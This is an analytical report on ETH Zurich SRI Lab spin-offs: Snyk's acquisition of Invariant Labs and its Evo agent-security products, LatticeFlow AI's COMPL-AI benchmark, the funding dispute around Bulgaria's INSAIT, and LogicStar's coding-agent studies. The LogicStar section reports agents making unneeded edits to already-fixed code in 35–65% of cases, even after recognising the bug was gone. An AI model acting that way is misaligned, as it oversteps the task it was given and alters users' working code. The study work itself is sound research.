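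The evidence that the lab's methods carried over into the product is weaker for Invariant than for DeepCode. Snyk Labs says that Invariant's work is rooted in LMQL and several related projects, most of which control the text a model produces. In both LMQL and Guardrails, a programmer writes constraints in a small language and ordinary software enforces them. But LMQL intervenes before the model chooses its next token, while Guardrails checks finished messages and tool calls. The founders probably reused the general approach more than any particular algorithm.

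The scanner, MCP-scan, has an even looser connection to the university. It is better seen as a product that ETH-trained researchers built at their company. Anthropic introduced MCP three months after Invariant became a spin-off, so the founders can't have brought a finished scanner with them from ETH.

The public record again includes no licence contract. VISCHER advised Snyk, as it had on DeepCode, and its team included an intellectual property specialist (Fallegger, 2025). Wenger Vieli advised Invariant's shareholders (Wenger Vieli, 2025). Neither firm mentions ETH's rights or whether the university held shares.

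Owning the code may have mattered less than usual. Guardrails was open source and the scanner's licence allows commercial use, so Snyk could have used the published versions without buying the company, but it would not have got the team. SiliconANGLE reported that the deal was "not solely a talent acquisition", which suggests that talent was a large part of it.

Fischer said at the time that he and his colleagues were excited to join Snyk. It is unclear whether he and Beurer-Kellner still work there, as neither seems to have publicly said who employs him since then.

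### From Invariant Labs to Evo

Invariant's tools first went to Snyk Labs. In October 2025, Snyk launched Evo, a group of products for securing AI systems, as an experimental preview (Snyk, 2025). It included an "MCP Scan Agent" based on what Snyk called "Snyk's pioneering MCP research". Snyk had bought Invariant four months earlier, so much of that research was presumably Invariant's.

More products followed in 2026. This table shows how closely each is connected to Invariant:

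| Snyk product | Purpose | Link to Invariant Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan | Finds and checks MCP servers and skills | Direct: the renamed MCP-scan |
| Agent Guard | Stops destructive commands while an agent works | Similar purpose to Guardrails, but no confirmed shared code |
| Snyk Studio | Checks code as agents write it | None stated |
| Evo AI-SPM | Lists the AI components in a company's software and enforces policies on them | None stated |
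| Evo Continuous Offensive Security | Attacks a customer's applications to find weaknesses | None stated |

There is strong public evidence that Snyk's Agent Scan began as mcp-scan. Homebrew's software catalogue lists mcp-scan as the former name of *snyk-agent-scan*, and the program still keeps its data in a folder called ".mcp-scan". Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, dates the code repository to 7 April 2025, eleven weeks before the sale. Snyk was still updating the code in late August 2026.

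Snyk's engineers may have reused Guardrails to build Agent Guard, or written something new with the same aim. Snyk (2026) offered Agent Guard as a private preview in March 2026 and described it as real-time enforcement, which Guardrails also does. Explorer, which SiliconANGLE had called Invariant's main product, lets developers inspect what an agent did. Snyk's announcements of October 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 do not mention Explorer or Invariant by name.

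In June, Snyk (2026) announced Evo Agentic Development Security, which was due to go on general sale on the 29th. It covers the tools that agents use, the actions they take and the code they write. These correspond to Agent Scan, Agent Guard and Snyk Studio respectively, so Invariant's clearest contribution is to the part covering tools. Continuous Offensive Security, which Snyk announced in August, is a separate line of work concerning automated attacks on applications.

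Snyk's figures show some use of these products but not their revenue. In March it reported more than 500 Evo scans during early access and more than 300 large customers for Snyk Studio. In June it published data from nearly 9,700 developers' computers. More than half had MCP servers installed, and one in 12 developers with such servers had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. Snyk decides which findings count as serious and sells products to address them. It doesn't report how many of the findings were false alarms.

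### Snyk's business in 2026

Evo arrived as Snyk's growth was slowing. Revenue rose 50% in 2023 but only 26% in 2024, to $278 million, and the operating loss was more than $188 million, according to CTech's *Snyk’s growth slows sharply in 2024, hits $278 million in revenue*. Sacra estimates that annual recurring revenue grew just 7% in the year to February 2026, to $326 million. It points to competition from GitHub and from larger security companies that include similar tools in their packages.

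Peter McKay, the chief executive who had bought both ETH companies, was replaced that month. He said Snyk needed a leader with "deep roots in product innovation and AI" (City AM, *Snyk founder Guy Podjarny makes surprise return to board*).

Within weeks of buying Invariant, Snyk reportedly cut 110 to 130 of its roughly 1,300 jobs, including software engineers, though it did not confirm the number given in Tech.eu's *Cybersecurity startup Snyk undergoes fresh wave of job cuts* (2025). In October 2026, Tech.eu reported that Snyk had laid off over 200 employees and had revenue above $300 million. It is unclear whether any of these cuts affected the former Invariant team.

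Little of that revenue can have come from Invariant's technology. Agent Scan was still a preview in March 2026, and the first Evo product built to secure coding agents was not due on general sale until the end of June. Snyk Code had been on sale for years and brought in about a third of the company's recurring revenue in 2024.

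## Vechev's other ventures: LatticeFlow AI, INSAIT and LogicStar

Snyk bought two of the SRI Lab's six spin-offs. Vechev also co-founded LatticeFlow AI, which tests other companies' AI systems, and LogicStar, which repairs software. In Bulgaria he set up INSAIT, a public research institute. People often work for several of these organisations at once, so it is even harder than with DeepCode to tell what belongs to the university and what belongs to a company.

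### Proving that a network's answer cannot change

The SRI Lab describes LatticeFlow's field as "robust ML", which was also one of the lab's main topics. A change to a photo that no person would notice can make a neural network misidentify the object in it. Testers can find such changes but can't rule them out, because there are too many to try. Robustness certification rules them out by calculating with ranges of values.

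Take a single neuron that looks at the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score:

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2

The answer is "damaged" if the score s is above 0. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, the score is lowest when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, and highest when they do the opposite, so it stays between 0.5 − 3ε and 0.5 + 3ε. The 3 is the sum of the two weights, ignoring the minus sign.

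| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Lowest score | Highest score | Is "damaged" certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | No |

In a full network, the calculation passes these ranges from layer to layer, and they tend to become too wide because it doesn't account for how values are related. Suppose a later neuron subtracts the score from a copy of that score. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the range 0.2 to 0.8 from itself gives −0.6 to 0.6. A proof can therefore fail even when the network is robust. More precise methods track how values are related, but they require more computation.

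Even a successful proof covers only small changes to one input. It can't show that the original answer was right, or that the network will handle a photo taken in fog.

### LatticeFlow AI: from proofs to tests

Vechev founded LatticeFlow AI with Petar Tsankov, its chief executive, Pavol Bielik, its chief technology officer, and Andreas Krause, an ETH professor who is also its scientific adviser. The founders link the company strongly to the lab, since Krause co-wrote the JSNice paper and Bielik co-wrote the paper that released JSNice's framework.

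The methods are less closely linked. By October 2022, LatticeFlow was selling a tool that searched customers' image collections for wrong labels and other flaws, and looked for kinds of images on which their models failed. In one collection of photos of damaged cars, people often pointed at the scratches, so models learned to treat a finger as a sign of damage. LatticeFlow fixed this by removing the fingers from the images, a useful repair that didn't require any proof about small changes to an input.

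The company raised $12 million that month, bringing its total to $14.8 million. In October 2024, LatticeFlow AI announced about $3 million more from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, for a platform that connects AI rules to technical tests. It has since moved further into AI governance, which means keeping an organisation's AI systems within laws and internal rules. In January 2026 it bought AI Sonar, a tool that finds the AI systems running on a company's computers, for an undisclosed price, according to MergerLinks' *LatticeFlow AI completed the acquisition of AI Sonar from CloudSphere* (2026). In September, LatticeFlow AI (2026) added a service in which its experts help customers with these assessments.

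LatticeFlow AI (2026) names SAP and KPMG as customers and says it tests AI agents by attacking them. In June it announced its "recognition" in a comparison of AI governance platforms by the research firm Gartner. On its download page for the report, however, the company says only that Gartner "mentioned" it, and it gives no rank in either place, so this is weak evidence of its position in the market.

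### COMPL-AI: turning a law into a test

The company's clearest current link to the lab is COMPL-AI, a set of tests for large language models based on the EU's AI Act. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started from the Act's six ethical principles, worked out what each requires of a model technically, and chose benchmarks to measure it. Their treatment of Article 50(1) shows the steps:

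1. The Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know that they are dealing with an AI.
2. Guldimann and colleagues interpret this as a requirement that the model must not claim to be human.
3. They wrote 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, in which the model should deny being human.
4. The score is the share of correct answers. A model that gets 70 right scores 95%.

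The benchmark is narrower than the Act's duty, which concerns what users know, because it measures only whether a model is honest when someone asks. A perfect score doesn't help users who never think to ask, and a company whose model scored badly might still fulfil the duty with a notice on its website.

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models. Almost all of them struggled with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and the smaller ones were generally weak on robustness and safety. Many of the benchmarks were also weak. Some of the privacy tests were too simple and brittle to support a conclusion, and there was no adequate test for explainability, which the Act also calls for. The models are now two years old, so these results don't show how current ones would perform.

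COMPL-AI can't certify that a model complies with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues warn that it is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. COMPL-AI tests only the model, while many of the Act's duties concern the whole product and how a company uses it. The Act also uses words such as "appropriate", which leave room for judges to decide how much is enough.

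### INSAIT and BgGPT

The Bulgarian government created INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, by decree in February 2021. Its partners are Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL. The institute opened in April 2022 as a special unit of Sofia University, and the state committed about €85 million to it over ten years. Vechev founded INSAIT, is its scientific director and chairs its supervisory board.

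Technology companies have added to the state's funding for INSAIT. Amazon's cloud division gave $1 million for salaries, scholarships and research on formal methods, according to Bulgarian National Radio (BNR)'s *Amazon Web Services donates $1 million for INSAIT*. Google awarded $500,000, according to BNR's *INSAIT with 500,000 USD award for AI development from a technology giant* (2026), and another $1 million late in 2026, according to INSAIT's *NEWS AND EVENTS*.

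INSAIT's best-known product is BgGPT, a family of language models for Bulgarian that it launched in 2023. INSAIT builds them by training existing models further. For one version, researchers trained Google's open Gemma 2 model on about 85 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 15 billion of English. Models often lose old skills as they learn a new language, so to help prevent this, the researchers included the English text and merged separate copies of the model trained on different parts of the data. BgGPT 3.0, which INSAIT announced in March 2026, also handles images and speech.

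People have downloaded BgGPT more than 450,000 times, according to INSAIT's figures in Mediapool.bg's *Колко струва INSAIT и какво получава България* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it. In at least one public-sector project, INSAIT and Bulgaria's National Audit Office launched a pilot of Odis, an AI assistant for auditors of public purchasing, according to Sofia University's *INSAIT and the National Audit Office Launch an AI-Powered Public Procurement Audit*.

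The institute has a strong research record for its age. It won Bulgaria's first ERC grant in engineering and natural sciences, according to INSAIT's *A Historic Achievement for Bulgaria*, and had eight papers at EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language processing. BNR reported that it also won one of six new EU "AI factories", a €90 million project, with Sofia Tech Park.

### The dispute over INSAIT's money

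In late November 2026, Dobroslav Dimitrov of the technology employers' group BRAIT criticized INSAIT in an interview with the Bulgarian site Mediapool.bg, *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026) ("The expensive myth of INSAIT"). He complained about a lack of transparency, companies abroad and risks to national security. Dimitrov is a member of the Bulgarian association of software companies, according to *Експерт* (2026). Such companies may compete with INSAIT for engineers and public money, but that doesn't invalidate his concerns.

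On 30 November the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office announced a check of the institute (Mediapool.bg, *Софийска градска прокуратура ще направи проверка на INSAIT*, 2026). Vechev replied that every euro INSAIT spends is subject to financial control. Boyko Borisov, leader of the GERB party, then defended the institute (Mediapool.bg, *Борисов*, 2026), while Prime Minister Rumen Radev blamed GERB activists for the attack on INSAIT and criticised the prosecutors (Mediapool.bg, *Румен Радев видя тенденциозна атака на ГЕРБ срещу INSAIT*, 2026).

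Much of the argument was about how much INSAIT had cost. The two sides used figures that measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million leva (about €82 million) | State funding, according to critics | INSAIT, disputing it |
| €28.56 million | State money provided over five years | INSAIT |
| €15 million | State money spent | Vechev and INSAIT's executive director, Borislav Petrov |
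| Over €65 million | Investment and donations attracted | Vechev and Petrov |
| €7.3 million | State budget funding, also planned for 2027 | Finance minister |

The last figure comes from BTA's *Deputy PM Donev Visits INSAIT at Sofia Tech Park*, and Vechev and Petrov's from Калоферов (2026), in *Мартин Вечев и Борислав Петров отхвърлят обвиненията срещу INSAIT*. The critics' figure is close to the state's ten-year commitment, so they may have counted money INSAIT has not yet received. INSAIT has presumably received the difference between €28.56 million and €15 million but not spent it. The €65 million is harder to judge without a list of what it includes.

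On 2 December the government announced that the state would get a seat on INSAIT's supervisory board and that the institute would start publishing its accounts, according to Mediapool.bg's *Държавата вкарва свой представител в INSAIT* (2026). Dimitrov's complaint about transparency therefore had some basis, whatever the prosecutors find.

### LogicStar and the studies of coding agents

Paskalev and Raychev of DeepCode started LogicStar in 2024 with Vechev and Mark Niklas Müller, who has a doctorate from ETH. LogicStar's agents check whether a reported bug is real, reproduce it and write a fix. Its investors included people from Snyk. INSAIT listed Paskalev as one of its entrepreneurship advisers.

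The SRI Lab and LogicStar study coding agents together. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from Python projects after the bugs had been correctly fixed. The agents could add tests or documentation but should have left the rest of the code alone. They made needless changes in 35–65% of cases, depending on the model. When the SRI Lab announced this work in March 2026, it said that agents try to "fix" correct code over half the time, which is too high for the best models. Müller and Raychev, both of LogicStar, were among the paper's five authors.

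The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested two models on code with a faulty repair, where the agent did need to act:

| Instruction | Correct code left alone: Sonnet 4.6 | Correct code left alone: GPT-5.4 mini | Faulty code left alone: Sonnet 4.6 | Faulty code left alone: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
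| Edit the code to solve the problem | 56.5% | 36.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

The blog post *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), a reply to the lab's announcement, blamed the instructions. The results for correct code partly support this. But the instruction that worked best on correct code also made agents more likely to ignore faulty code, so it replaced some errors with others. Agents also sometimes changed the code even when they noticed that the bug had already been fixed. When Sonnet 4.6 had to reproduce the bug first, it recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of cases but left the code alone in only 65.5%.

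Müller and Raychev also worked on a study of context files, in which developers describe a project for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) found that these files generally didn't help agents complete more tasks, but raised costs by over 20% on average. Agents followed the instructions in them well, so the files can still be useful for unusual coding rules.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., October 2026) tested whether agents could find bugs without a bug report. Paina and Müller work at LogicStar, and the other two authors, including Vechev, work at ETH. The team collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025, then had ten models search the code as it stood on that date.

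Agents that had to search a whole project at once found under 1% of these bugs. Splitting the files into small groups raised the share roughly tenfold, and the best run found 20.8%. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug the maintainers had fixed. A panel of language models judged 84% of the other findings to be real bugs, and its verdicts usually agreed with a human's. The agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. Paina and colleagues checked 100 entries in the list of maintainers' bugs by hand and rejected 12 of them.

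These results are useful to LogicStar, which sells a remedy for such weaknesses. LogicStar's *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (June 2026) listed six benchmarks by "our team" and called the pattern they revealed the company's foundation. Five of the six appeared at conferences in 2025 or 2026, after LogicStar had started, so they can't all have been its foundation. Crediting "our team" also obscures how much ETH contributed. The study on correct code has five authors, and three of them, including the first author, gave ETH as their affiliation.

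### ChainSecurity and NetFabric

ChainSecurity, which PwC bought in 2020, is clearly connected to the lab's research because it audits smart contracts and the SRI Lab built verifiers for them. Auditors also read contracts themselves, so this doesn't show how much of the company's work relied on the lab's tools. NetFabric, which is still independent, is harder to connect to the lab's research because the SRI Lab describes it only as "AI for systems", without naming a method.

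### The same people in several roles

Vechev advises LogicStar, which sells bug fixes made by coding agents, and he also publishes studies of how such agents fail. He co-founded LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, and helped write the tests it advertises. Paskalev, who runs LogicStar, is also listed among LatticeFlow AI's investors and advisers.

One advantage of this arrangement is that company engineers know which problems customers have, and academics have a reason to publish what they find. Researchers from ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI worked together on COMPL-AI, which was ready by October 2024, after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act in March. The network also gives researchers a way to stay in the region or return to it. Raychev went from Snyk to INSAIT and then to LogicStar, which has offices in Sofia and Zurich.

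The main risk is that the group's commercial ties influence what it chooses to study. Even an accurate benchmark can help a company by drawing attention to the weakness that the company claims to fix. Gloaguen and colleagues tested widely available agents on correct code, but they didn't test LogicStar's product, so their results can't show that it does better. If the code and data are public, outsiders can check the measurements, but they can't check which studies the group decided against.

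The COMPL-AI paper lists Vechev under ETH and INSAIT, and the two 2026 studies of correct code and bug finding list him under ETH alone. The companies he co-founded appear only as affiliations of some of his co-authors, so the author lists don't show his own connection to them. That is normal for an adviser, who isn't an employee, but readers would want to know about the connection. Google supports INSAIT, and OpenAI is working with Vechev on hidden marks that identify AI-written text, according to INSAIT. These ties are also potential conflicts of interest because PROBE compares models from both companies, but there is no sign that they influenced the results. The model with the best balance between finding known bugs and avoiding other reports came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

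Rules on outside work can limit these conflicts. The EFK noted that some of the Swiss federal institutes cap professors' stakes in spin-offs, but it is unclear what limits ETH or INSAIT has set for Vechev. INSAIT's structure has a further weakness, because its scientific director chairs the board that supervises the institute. The new state representative could act as a check on him, but one who answers to the government could also bring politics into research decisions.
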